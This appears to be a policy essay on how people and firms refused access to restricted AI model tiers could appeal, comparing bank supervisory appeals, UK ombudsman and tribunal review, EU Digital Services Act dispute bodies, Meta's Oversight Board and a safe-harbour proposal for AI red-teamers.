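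The GDPR protects individuals, so a company can't use Article 22 to challenge a refusal made by software. This excludes many of the refusals with the most at stake, including those where an organisation has applied for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers. A hospital that is wrongly refused has no right under the GDPR to a human reviewer, though a self-employed tester might.

An organisation's staff have rights over their own data. In the invented Marlow Testing case, Anna Price could ask what the AI company had recorded about her certificate and have the surname corrected, which might solve the firm's problem. She probably could not contest the refusal itself, because it was a decision about Marlow and affected her only indirectly.

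A gatekeeper can give organisations the same review that it owes to individuals. The cost should be modest because far fewer organisations apply. The review also matters because wrongly refusing a hospital or a water company can harm thousands of people other than the applicant.

### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch guide treats human involvement as real only if the reviewer can change the outcome and has the means to judge when to do so. For access decisions, the reviewer needs the record of the case, enough time to study it, the competence to assess it and the power to reverse the refusal.

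The record should contain everything relevant to the decision, including facts the software did not use. In one of the guide's examples, software flags an employee for clocking in late when they had been at the dentist. Similarly, the reviewer of a ban needs the tester's contract with the client as well as the flagged requests, and should be able to contact the tester if something is missing. The reviewer cannot interpret a danger score of 0.5 without knowing what produced it and how other users score.

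The guide sets no minimum review time, because decisions with small consequences need less, but it warns against daily targets. It cites research on social media moderators who had only a few seconds for each post, and whose presence mostly gave the impression that people were in charge. A reviewer who has to review 100 bans in a morning will be in much the same position.

A competent reviewer knows the subject as well as the software. Someone who has never tested networks professionally may be unable to tell an authorised break-in from an attack, and will be tempted to trust the software's score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests letting reviewers consult each other. A generalist could then handle most appeals and pass the difficult ones to a security specialist.

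Reviewers must be able to use their power in practice. In another of the guide's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance has been linked to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the system. Reviewers also need to know that the company won't punish them for an honest mistake, or they will behave like the Polish employment staff. The company can still check the quality of their work.

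None of this needs to be elaborate. An employee could review the Estonian resident's case in perhaps ten minutes, given the rejected photos, the software's reason for rejecting each one, and some knowledge of what a genuine Estonian permit looks like. The employee would also need to be able to mark the applicant as verified, which OpenAI's support staff can't do, even if they have the time.

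## Appeal within the organisation that refused

Even if OpenAI gave an employee the power to verify the Estonian resident, that employee would still work for OpenAI. If they reported to the person who designed the identity check, every successful appeal would expose a mistake by their manager. An internal appeal can't remove this conflict of interest, but a gatekeeper can reduce it by choosing who hears appeals, whom they report to, how far they defer to the first decision, what new evidence they accept, and whether they can impose a harsher outcome.

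US banks have been able to appeal their supervisors' findings since the 1990s. Their experience is a useful test because a bank must keep dealing with its supervisor long after the appeal, much as a security firm will need the AI company again.

### How banks appeal against their supervisors

Government examiners inspect most US banks about once a year. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk, and give it an overall rating. A rating of 3 or worse often leads to an enforcement order. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* adds that a financial group in less than satisfactory condition may need the Federal Reserve's written approval before it starts new activities.

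In 1994 Congress required the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions to hear appeals against their examiners' findings. The reviewer must not report, even indirectly, to the official who made the decision, and the agency must protect banks from retaliation. Congress did not specify a standard of review. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (Julie Andersen Hill, 2015) describes how differently the agencies set the remaining rules.

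The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has an ombudsman who reports directly to the head of the agency. A bank can appeal first to the official in charge of its examiners or go straight to the ombudsman, as about 80% do. The first ombudsman, Samuel Golden, decided most cases afresh and could be harsher than the examiners. He or his staff visited the bank in about 95% of cases. His successor, Larry Hattix, said he deferred to neither side. He rarely visited banks, however, and Hill questions how he could settle factual disputes from his office.

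The Federal Reserve assembled a new panel for each appeal, often with staff from another regional Reserve Bank. A bank that lost could appeal to the president of its regional Reserve Bank and then to a governor in Washington. A bank's chances could depend on its region, because panels in New York considered each case afresh, those in Kansas City usually did not, and most other regions had no stated standard.

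The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, sent a bank's appeal first to the director of the division that had examined it, and then to a committee of senior officials. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) had a similar process for credit unions. Its regional office looked at the complaint first, then a committee of three senior staff, whose names the agency long kept secret.

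### How few appealed and how few won

Hill used freedom-of-information requests and published decisions to count the appeals up to 2012. The FDIC and NCUA figures below include appeals that ended at the first stage, with the officials who oversaw the examiners.

| Agency and period | Appeals | Examiners fully upheld | Bank or credit union won at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC ombudsman, 1994–2012 | 157 | 90 | 63 (40%) |
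| Federal Reserve, 2001–2012 | 25 | 17 | 5 (20%) |
| FDIC, 2005–2012 | 58 | 35 | 5 (9%) |
| NCUA, 2002–2012 | 142 | 99 | 26 (18%) |

The remaining appeals mostly ended without a ruling for either side, for example because the bank withdrew or the agency found the matter ineligible.

Banks did best at the OCC, the only agency that let them go directly to a permanent reviewer outside the examination staff. This suggests that independence helps but doesn't prove it, because the agencies supervised different institutions and banks may have brought stronger cases to a reviewer they trusted.

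Appeals were rare. The OCC's ombudsman decided 21 appeals in 1994 and 9 in 2012, when the agency supervised 1,783 banks. The NCUA's committee issued six decisions in 18 years. The only credit union to win had been refused a $5,000 grant reimbursement.

### Why they stayed away

In a 2010 survey by the credit unions' trade association, about one in five respondents had wanted to appeal an examination but had not. Two-thirds of these feared retaliation by examiners, and nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference. Of the credit unions with concerns about their examination, more than a third had not appealed because they didn't know they could. The survey suggests that the NCUA's executive director was wrong to take the small number of appeals as a sign that examinations were working.

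Unhappy credit unions may have been more likely to answer the survey, but that cannot explain the whole gap. The NCUA supervised 6,819 credit unions in 2012. If only 1% had wanted to appeal that year, there would have been 68 of them, more than twice the 31 that contacted a regional office to dispute a finding.

It is harder to establish whether examiners did retaliate. Hattix had sent a few complaints to the agency's inspector general for investigation. One credit union told the NCUA's committee that staff had demanded extra monthly reports because it had complained about an examiner, but the committee replied that retaliation was outside its remit. Even if the demand was justified, the committee's answer would have done little to reassure other credit unions.

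The OCC did more to reassure its banks. Golden travelled over 200,000 miles in his first year to explain the process and persuade banks that it was safe to use. The ombudsman also asks each bank about retaliation 60 days after the decision, and again after its next examination. If there is a problem, the ombudsman can recommend excluding the examiners involved from that bank's next examination.

Secrecy may also have discouraged appeals. The OCC and the FDIC published decisions with the banks' names removed, but the Federal Reserve and the NCUA did not publish theirs, so the institutions they supervised could not see which arguments had worked.

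### Deciding afresh or deferring

Hill argues that internal reviewers should decide both the facts and the rules afresh. For example, an examiner might mark down a loan, believing that the building securing it has lost value. If the examiner followed the agency's policy but got the value wrong, a reviewer who checks only for compliance with that policy will uphold the mistake.

Hill points out that the reasons courts often defer to government agencies mostly don't apply to review inside an agency. Judges may know less about banking than the agency does, but an internal reviewer usually has more experience than the examiner. Court deference also lets an agency apply one interpretation across the country, whereas different interpretations persist if an internal reviewer defers to each examiner.

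The same reasoning applies to AI companies. In the invented Marlow Testing case, one tester's certificate was in a different surname. A reviewer who asked only whether it was reasonable to doubt the certificate would uphold the refusal, even if both testers were qualified, while a reviewer deciding afresh would ask whether the certificate belonged to her.

One objection to deciding appeals afresh is that banks might hide information from examiners and produce it on appeal. Hill thinks this unlikely, because banks must comply with the examiners' instructions in the meantime and don't want to antagonise them. Refused AI users would gain even less by holding back evidence, because they would have no access until they won. Deciding afresh also takes more time, so a lighter check is reasonable when little is at stake.

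A reviewer who decides a case afresh can still demand near-certainty before granting access to the most dangerous tools. One side must also bear the burden of proof, and that side loses when the evidence is unclear. It makes sense for new applicants to have to prove that they qualify, but a company that bans an existing user for misconduct should have to show that the misconduct happened.

### New evidence and harsher results

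The FDIC's reviewers consider only the facts as they stood when the examiners made their finding, because a rating describes the bank at that time. The bank needs the reviewers' permission to submit any evidence of those facts that it did not show the division director.

An access decision is about whether someone can safely use a model from now on, so an AI company should be more generous about new evidence. If Marlow sends a marriage certificate that it could have sent earlier, the reviewer should accept it. If Marlow has since hired another certified tester, a new application may be quicker, but there is little point in making the firm start again if a reviewer already has the file open. The staff who made the original decision should have a short time to check new documents, because a forger can use an appeal to submit a better forgery.

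Deciding afresh gave Golden the power to reach a harsher decision, but such a power can deter people from appealing. Suppose a firm applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access and gets only the lower tier, Defense Access. If appealing could lose it that tier too, it might not appeal even with a good case. The reviewer should therefore not take away existing access. A reviewer who finds signs of an attack can report them to the staff who handle bans. Those staff would make a separate decision, which the firm could also appeal.

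### The FDIC's new appeals office

Banks complained for years that the FDIC's committee was too close to the examiners. An article in the ABA Banking Journal compared it unfavourably with American football, where officials who did not make the original call review the replay.

The FDIC replaced its appeals committee with an independent Office of Supervisory Appeals in January 2021, but brought the committee back in May 2022, before the office had considered any appeals. It proposed the office again in July 2025 and adopted the final rules in January 2026. An AI company could abolish its internal appeal just as easily, unless a contract or a law prevented it.

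The second version of the office opened on 4 August 2026 with three reviewing officials, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026). In *Guidelines to Establish the Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026), the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said the officials would be outside hires whose only job was to decide appeals. The FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* bar its current employees from serving as reviewing officials. Officials serve fixed terms, and the office reports to the chairman's office and is separate from the divisions that examine banks.

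Three officials hear each appeal. At least one must have experience of supervising or examining banks, and at least one must have worked in the industry, a requirement the FDIC added after bankers asked for it. The panel defers to neither side, but the bank has the burden of proof. With only three officials in post, one illness or conflict of interest would leave a panel short. The chairman can then appoint a temporary member or let the office continue with fewer people.

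The office's independence is limited. A bank must still go to the division director first, although Julie Hill had recommended letting banks appeal directly to the office. The FDIC's lawyers also read every decision before it goes out, and the officials must revise any that the lawyers find contrary to law or FDIC policy. One commenter objected that this made the lawyers the real final authority. The FDIC replied that the lawyers would not judge the merits of an appeal, but this may be hard to avoid when the dispute is about what a policy means.

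Banks can now also appeal the findings behind some proposed enforcement actions. The FDIC still excludes cases about unsafe practices, money laundering and sanctions because they may be urgent, but a bank can contest those actions in a formal hearing. AI companies should be wary of copying this exclusion for suspected attackers, who would usually have no such hearing.

It is too early to judge the office by its results. Its panels have 90 days to meet and another 45 to announce a decision, so an appeal filed on opening day might not be decided until 17 December. If more banks do appeal, the office may not be the only reason. The law firm Cravath advised banks in 2026 that it was an ideal time to push back against examiners, partly because the agencies' leaders wanted examinations to focus on serious risks. Under different leaders, banks might become reluctant to appeal again.

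The Federal Reserve also changed its appeals process in 2020, cutting three levels to two and giving the first to staff from outside the Reserve Bank concerned, who must not defer to that Reserve Bank. By February 2026 the OCC was proposing changes too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026).

### Separating investigators from decision-makers

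When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposes a fine or another formal measure, the law generally requires that someone who did not gather the evidence take part in the decision before it becomes final.

The FCA's Regulatory Decisions Committee decides contested disciplinary cases. Most of its members come from outside the FCA, and it has its own legal advisers. If the committee finds the FCA investigators' case strong enough, it sends the firm a warning notice. The firm can then respond before the committee makes its decision. If the firm disagrees with the decision, it can go to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court.

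In November 2021 the FCA moved several types of decision from the committee to its own senior staff. These included refusing or cancelling a firm's permission to do business and restricting what it could do, the FCA decisions most like an access decision. The FCA wanted to act faster against firms that might harm customers, while critics worried that staff would agree too readily with their colleagues. The change removed the outside members from these decisions, but the FCA generally still has to involve someone who did not gather the evidence.

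The number of refusals before and after the change can't show whether outsiders had made decisions fairer, because the FCA was also trying to be tougher on firms at the time. A better test would be to give similar cases to both groups and compare their decisions.

An AI company could divide the work in the same way. The team that monitors accounts would propose a permanent ban, and someone outside that team would hear the user's side before deciding. In an emergency, the company could suspend the account before the hearing.

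### Building an internal appeal at an AI company

The reviewer should be independent of both the team that vets users and the sales team. A vetting manager may not want to admit a mistake, and a sales manager may want a large customer back. Having the reviewer report to the board, or to a senior executive who runs neither team, would reduce both pressures.

For difficult cases, the company could pair someone who knows how attackers behave with someone who has worked as a security tester. It could hire them part-time from outside for a fixed term, as the FDIC does, as long as they don't work for a competitor of the refused user. A small company may have to settle for an employee who took no part in the decision.

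Refused users should be able to choose between asking the vetting team for a quick correction and going straight to the reviewer. A quick correction suits cases where the team misread a document, while going to the reviewer suits users who think the team has already made up its mind.

Fear of retaliation is likely to be a problem here too. A security tester may worry that disputing a refusal will attract closer monitoring or count against the next application. The company can promise in the refusal notice that it won't penalise anyone for appealing in good faith. To keep that promise, it should not tell staff who assess later applications about the appeal, but should still show them any evidence of wrongdoing. The reviewer should also contact appellants a few months later, as the OCC's ombudsman does, and be able to investigate complaints.

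The company should publish short, anonymous summaries of its appeal decisions so that users can see what kind of evidence works. Before publishing a decision, the FDIC shows the bank its proposed redactions, because the bank may notice an identifying detail that officials missed. An AI company would also need to remove anything that revealed its detection methods.

FDIC reviewers can't overturn a finding if the result would conflict with FDIC policy. If a bank's appeal seeks to change a policy, the agency's lawyers refer the matter to the chairman's office. An AI company's reviewers may need similar limits, or they could end up writing a separate set of rules one case at a time. But when the same rule keeps producing bad refusals, reviewers should be able to refer the rule to the people who wrote it and get a written answer.

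### Signs that an internal appeal is failing

In their comments on the FDIC's proposal, Rozansky and Barris asked for a process that banks "will use in practice". Low use is the easiest warning sign to spot, but like the others, it can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody appeals | Users don't know they can, fear retaliation or expect to lose | Few decisions are wrong, or the vetting team corrects mistakes before anyone appeals |
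| Almost every appeal fails | Reviewers defer to the first decision | The first decisions are good, or many attackers appeal |
| Many users receive identical replies | Nobody is reading the appeals | Many users have the same problem, such as an expired certificate |
| Appeals never change a rule | Reviewers can't reach the people who write the rules | The rules are sound and the mistakes are about individual facts |
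| Users withdraw many appeals | The process is too slow, or staff discourage them | The company fixes the problem while the appeal is pending |

The company can often find out which explanation is right by asking refused users why they did not appeal and having someone independent reread a sample of files. This requires usable records. When the NCUA's appeals committee changed chairs in late 2011, the outgoing chair handed over the committee's files in a cardboard box.

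## Review by an outside body

A gatekeeper can abolish its own appeals office, as the FDIC once did. Under outside review, the gatekeeper no longer decides the appeal, but the outside body may still depend on the gatekeeper to fund it, provide the files it needs or carry out its decisions.

### The Financial Ombudsman Service

British customers who lose a bank account can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up as a quick, informal alternative to the courts. They must complain to the bank first, and the bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure, according to the service's *Bank account closures*. An investigator then looks at the case and gives a view. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the bank if the customer accepts it. A customer who rejects it can still go to court.

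The service usually asks the bank for its reasons and supporting evidence, any internal policy on closures, records of its contact with the customer, and proof of whether the customer could access their money during the notice period. If the bank was wrong, the service can make it repay losses, pay compensation for distress or reopen the account.

The Financial Ombudsman Service is reluctant to reopen accounts. In *DRN-5890815*, a 2026 decision, Mr C complained that Bank of Scotland had closed his account without explanation. The ombudsman wrote that the service "won't usually say that a bank must keep a customer", because offering an account is a commercial decision. The exceptions are closures that result from a mistake, rest on plainly unfair reasons or break the bank's own terms. Mr C also wanted the bank to give vulnerable customers more notice, but the ombudsman had no power over the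 bank's procedures.

Another customer, Mr G, wanted HSBC to reinstate his account or open a new one. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6220139*, the ombudsman relied on material that HSBC had supplied in confidence, and Mr G lost without learning what it was. A user refused access to an AI model would benefit from a similar review because someone outside the company would have read the evidence, but the user could not point out mistakes in evidence they had not seen.

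Many customers do better than Mr C and Mr G. The Treasury Committee (2024), a committee of MPs, published figures showing that the service received 3,858 complaints about account closures in the year to March 2024, up from 2,281 three years earlier. The service found for the customer in 36% of cases, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years. It received about 4,000 complaints the following year but did not publish how many it upheld, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*.

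Customers counted in the 36% did not necessarily get their accounts back, because someone can win on the grounds that the bank gave too little notice and receive compensation instead. The figure also isn't an error rate for closures in general. Banks closed an estimated 408,000 accounts that year, so fewer than one closure in 100 led to a complaint to the ombudsman, and the customers who complained probably had stronger cases or more at stake than the rest.

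*Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) reported that 705 of the 3,858 complaints involved concerns about financial crime or a customer with political connections. These 705 are the closest equivalent to an AI company turning away a suspected attacker. Their number had almost trebled since 2020/21, so an AI ombudsman should expect many of its cases to be hard.

Financial firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service, which in April 2026 set their shared levy at £86 million and the charge for each case at £680. A firm pays even when it wins, although the charge falls to £500 if a professional representative brought the case. Firms can't choose which ombudsman hears a complaint, so paying gives them little influence over the result.

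Professional representatives, mostly companies that bring claims for a share of the winnings, brought 152,772 cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service in 2024/25, and customers or their representatives withdrew or abandoned almost half of the complaints about unaffordable lending. The service began charging representatives in April 2025, and their cases fell to 51,253 in 2025/26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Legal uncertainty over car-finance complaints caused some of that fall. Still, charging repeat filers while keeping the service free for individuals seems a sensible way to discourage weak appeals, and an AI ombudsman could do the same if firms began contesting bans in bulk.

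In the same year the service resolved 224,261 complaints at an average cost of about £1,175. Excluding car-finance commission cases, it resolved 46% within three months and 77% within six. A six-month wait may be tolerable in a dispute about money, but it is too long for someone who needs a model now.

### Changes to the ombudsman's powers

The service decides what is "fair and reasonable", which is broader than what is legal. MoneySavingExpert, a consumer website, tells readers that the service can rule against a company that has acted within the law. Firms have long disliked this power.

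A government bill would require the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules. Where a rule was ambiguous, the ombudsman would have to ask the FCA what it meant. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill moved from the Lords to the Commons in September 2026 and was still before Parliament in late November. The ombudsman service has also been making changes that don't need a new law. These include wider powers to dismiss cases and a registration stage, so that investigators receive only complaints that are ready for them, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026).

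Limiting the ombudsman to checking whether a bank followed the rules is defensible because a regulator, the FCA, writes them. AI companies write their own access rules. Anthropic's published conditions for the vetted programme let it act at its "sole discretion", so an ombudsman who could check only whether Anthropic had followed them would have to uphold any withdrawal of access. An AI ombudsman would need either the wider fairness test or access rules written by someone outside the company.

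The bill would also have the Treasury, rather than the FCA, appoint the service's chair. At a UK parliamentary hearing, MPs asked the interim chair, Liam Coleman, what safeguards would stop ministers from pressing the service for decisions that suited the government. The concern would be greater for AI access, since the White House has had its own views on who should get the strongest models. The British service also answers to Parliament, and a 2025 UK Parliament report notes that committees can call its board members to give evidence.

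### The Upper Tribunal

A firm that the FCA refuses to authorise has 28 days to take the decision to the Upper Tribunal. The judges hear the evidence themselves and can consider material that the FCA never saw, but they can't grant the authorisation. Section 133 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them either dismiss the case or send it back to the FCA with findings. The findings can cover the facts, the law, what the FCA should take into account and what steps it should take, and the FCA must make its new decision in line with them.

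The tribunal has more power over fines than over authorisations. In a case about a fine, it decides what action is appropriate, and the FCA has to take it. This is because a fine punishes something that has already happened, which a tribunal is well placed to establish, whereas an authorisation is partly a forecast of how a firm will behave, and the FCA has to supervise the firm afterwards. In 2012 Parliament narrowed the tribunal's powers over decisions such as authorisations so that it would not replace the FCA's forecast with its own.

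The case of Tariq Carrimjee, an investment manager, involved both kinds of decision. In 2013 the FCA decided to fine him and ban him from the industry over his dealings with a client who was planning to manipulate the market. Bans on individuals fall under the same limit as refused authorisations. In 2015 the tribunal upheld the fine but told the FCA to reconsider the ban. The FCA replaced it with a narrower ban covering only compliance oversight and money-laundering reporting. He challenged that too, and the tribunal upheld it in 2016.

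Carrimjee got a better outcome without the tribunal deciding what he should be allowed to do, but it took about three years. A refused user who wins a case like this can still lose when the gatekeeper makes its new decision.

Sending a case back to the AI company is most effective when the refusal depends on one disputed fact. In the hypothetical Marlow Testing case, a tribunal could find that Anna Price and Anna Hughes are the same person. The company would have to accept that finding and, because Marlow met all the other requirements, would have no remaining ground for refusal. Sending a case back is much less effective when the company refused because of a general impression that the applicant is risky, since the company can correct one fact, form the same impression and refuse again.

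### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. Platforms, apart from small ones, must run a free internal complaints system that users can use for at least six months after a decision, and they can't rely on software alone to decide complaints. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Unlike the GDPR's right to human review, these rules protect organisations as well as individuals.

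The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body should decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or 180 if the case is very complex. The platform must deal with the body in good faith, but the decision does not bind either side, so the platform can leave the account closed even if the user wins.

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had decided more than 1,500 cases in its first months and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them. That figure includes default decisions, where the user won because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so it reflects platforms' failure to cooperate as well as their mistakes. The European Commission gives a lower figure for the first half of 2025, when users won 52% of the closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok across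 all the certified bodies.

Default decisions, which favor the user when a platform fails to hand over its file, are a simple way to encourage platforms to cooperate. They do little harm in a dispute over a photo deleted from Facebook, but they would be dangerous for AI access, because a suspected attacker could get a hacking tool if the AI company failed to send the file. A fine for each late file would put pressure on the company without giving access to an applicant whom nobody has checked.

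Users also choose which certified body hears their dispute. A body that sides with users more often may attract more cases and so earn more fees. National regulators can withdraw a body's certificate, but they would have to review its decisions to know whether it had become too generous to users.

Most access decisions fall outside these rules. Article 21 applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information from their users and spread it to the public at the users' request. A private conversation with Claude or ChatGPT doesn't fit that definition. A feature that lets users publish what they have made comes much closer, which may be why OpenAI's most complete appeals procedure covers the sharing of custom GPTs. Chatbots that search the web may count as search engines, which have other duties under the Act but fall outside Article 21.

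Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act. Its overview doesn't list them, though it mentions account-level action and the blocking of illegal web addresses in search results. A user banned for material they published through Claude might therefore be able to use Article 21. An applicant refused Red Team Access could not, because the Act covers decisions about content a user has provided, and refusing an application doesn't remove anything or close an account.

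### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an outside review body called the Oversight Board. The board, whose members include lawyers, academics and former politicians, began taking cases in October 2020. Meta must carry out its decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations but need not adopt them.

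Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back, so board members are protected from losing their pay over an unwelcome decision. But the company still decides whether to add more when the trust runs low.

The board hears very few cases. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, so an ordinary user's chance of a hearing was about one in 8,000. It overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of the cases it decided, but that figure is almost useless for estimating how often Meta is wrong, because the board picks cases that raise difficult or important questions and Meta often changes its mind after a case is picked.

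The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned access to the platform. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May the board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed, although it could have ordered the company to restore the account. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

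People disagree about whether the board is independent. Its defenders point to the trust and to the many decisions that have gone against Meta. However, Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members. It also wrote the rules the board applies and holds most of the data the board needs. Meta did not consult the board before loosening its rules on hate speech in January 2025, and the board later criticised the change as hasty.

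Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that an appeal body can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, which helps to justify how the company uses its power, but can't justify the company having that power at all. He argues that this second justification has to come from rules made by institutions the public already accepts as representing it, such as legislatures and regulators. He also cites research by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek showing that Meta's board improved transparency, but that its reliance on Meta limited its independence, access to data and influence on what Meta did next.

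Abiri's argument is about what people will accept, and the experiments on whether appeals make decisions seem fair gave mixed results. Those results don't affect his practical point that a user who has been refused access gains little from a reviewer who can see only what the company chooses to send.

| | Financial Ombudsman Service | Upper Tribunal | Article 21 bodies | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
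| Who pays | Financial firms, through a levy and case fees | Taxpayers; each side normally pays its own lawyers | Mostly the platforms | Meta, through a trust |
| Who appoints | The FCA appoints the chair; the bill would give this to the Treasury | The state, through the usual process for judges | Each body hires its own reviewers; a national regulator certifies the body | The trustees; Meta chose the first co-chairs |
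| What the reviewer may see | The bank's file, including confidential material | Evidence from both sides, old and new | What the user and the platform send | What Meta and the user send, plus public comments |
| Does the result bind? | Yes, if the customer accepts it | Yes, but on authorisations it can only send the case back | No | Yes on individual posts; no on policy |
| Speed | 77% within six months, leaving out car-finance commission | Often more than a year | Legal limit of 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | Usually months; faster for urgent cases |
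| How often decisions change | 36% of closure complaints in 2023/24 | Too few cases for a useful rate | 52% of closed cases about three large platforms in early 2025 | About 90% of selected cases in 2023 |

### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed an outside reviewer well before the vetted cybersecurity programmes began. The researchers were worried for people who test AI models for flaws. To find out whether a model will explain how to build a weapon, a tester has to ask it, which breaks the company's rules. Some testers had lost their accounts. One artist showed that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the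 seven AI companies they examined.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises to researchers. The legal promise is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical promise is to try not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to restore any account the company closed because of good-faith research. The company would not be the only judge of good faith.

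The technical promise would work through registration. Before starting, researchers would tell the company who they were, which institution they belonged to, what they planned to study, which forbidden topics this involved and how long it would take. If the company's software later flagged an account, staff would look for its registration and check whether the institution was recognised, whether the flagged requests matched the plan, and whether the researcher had published any flaw without reporting it first. If the company still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would use published criteria and answer within a set time, such as 30 days.

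Registration gives the reviewer a plan filed in advance, which is much better evidence than an explanation written after the user lost the account. The self-employed tester in Madrid could have filed the client's contract before the authorised break-in, and a reviewer could have checked its dates and targets against the flagged requests within minutes.

Because an attacker can also file a plan, Longpre and colleagues propose asking the applicant's institution to vouch for the work, which they think would probably stop the vast majority of malicious users. Nobody has tested that, and the proposal dates from when models were much weaker. They acknowledge that the risk of misuse needs more study. The check would also do little for independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them and whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher tiers already exclude.

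Under this proposal, the reviewer could in effect order access, because the company would have promised to restore wrongly suspended accounts. But the promise would be voluntary, and the company could withdraw it unless it was part of a contract. The proposal also doesn't specify who would pay the reviewer. As written, it protects people who study AI models but not people who use a model to find flaws in other software. The same registration could cover both groups, and this would be easy to try because Anthropic and OpenAI already collect much of the information from applicants.

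### Letting someone else vet the users

Longpre and colleagues also suggested taking the first decision away from the companies. A university, government body or charity would approve researchers and give them access through its own account keys. The company could trace any misuse to that organisation, which would be responsible for it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary to give outside researchers access to its data.

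An organisation like this would grant access as well as review refusals. That could make access fairer, because a university has less reason than an AI company to turn away the company's critics. But Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might work with only a few organisations or leave out the more critical ones. A researcher whom the university turned down would also need a way to appeal its decision.

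In a more modest version, the outside organisation would certify facts and leave the decision to the company. A notary could confirm that the Estonian resident's permit was genuine. A professional association could confirm that a tester was qualified, and that Price and Hughes were the same person. Such an organisation couldn't order access, but if the company agreed to accept its certificates, they would prevent many of the mistakes that lead to appeals. This version would require little of the company and could start before anyone had agreed on an ombudsman.

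### An ombudsman that the AI companies pay for

Abiri's model for private companies is an internal appeal, separate from the staff who made the decision, followed by an external ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. He sets conditions for the outside stage:

- The company must not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears.
- The reviewer must have a guaranteed right to see the record, including material about how the system works if the decision depended on it.
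- The time limits should be short and public, and the company's silence should not count as a refusal.
- A public register should show the appeals, their results and any rules that changed because of them.

The Financial Ombudsman Service meets the first two conditions because the law requires financial firms to take part. An AI company doesn't need a licence like a financial firm's to offer a chatbot. Until a legislature required AI companies to join, an ombudsman would have to rely on a contract with each company, and a company that disliked the decisions could let its contract lapse. A long fixed term and money paid in advance would help, as they do for Meta's Oversight Board.

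The cost of outside review looks manageable. Anthropic rejected about 50,300 appeals in the second half of 2025. If 5% of those users had gone on to an ombudsman, it would have received cases at a rate of about 5,000 a year. At the British service's average of £1,175 per case, that would cost about £5.9 million a year. The cost per case could be much higher for restricted tiers, where reviewers need security expertise, or lower for simple bans.

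How companies pay for outside review matters more than how much they pay. MoneySavingExpert says it is common for companies to "just roll over and pay out" once the ombudsman is involved, to avoid a full investigation. In banking, this mostly costs the bank money. In a dispute about AI access, giving in means granting access, which may harm someone else. An AI company facing a £680 fee over a customer who pays £20 a month would be tempted to restore the account without examining the case. For restricted tiers, companies should therefore pay a levy that doesn't depend on the number of cases. A case fee is reasonable for ordinary accounts, where wrongly restoring one does less damage.

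An ombudsman should be able to order a company to restore an ordinary account. The British service already has the equivalent power but is reluctant to use it because banks are free to choose their customers. That reason is weaker when a company has accused a user of misconduct that never happened. For a restricted tier, the ombudsman could order access if the company refused it solely because of a factual error, as with Marlow. If the company refused because of a judgement about risk, it is safer for the ombudsman to send the case back with binding findings.

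### A regulator

Unlike any of these reviewers, a regulator could write the access criteria. It could decide that water utilities of a certain size should qualify for a defensive tier, or that companies must accept any valid EU residence permit. People who object to a rule could then complain to the regulator. If a legislature gave it the power, the regulator could also order a company to admit a particular user.

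A regulator with the power to order access would probably use it sparingly. Its officials will have to explain themselves in public if they order access for someone who then attacks a hospital, but hardly anyone will notice if they leave a good security firm locked out. Companies face the same imbalance, so moving the decision to a regulator doesn't remove the tendency to refuse too many people. A regulator that approves customer lists also becomes a gatekeeper, so its refusals need review by a court or tribunal it doesn't control.

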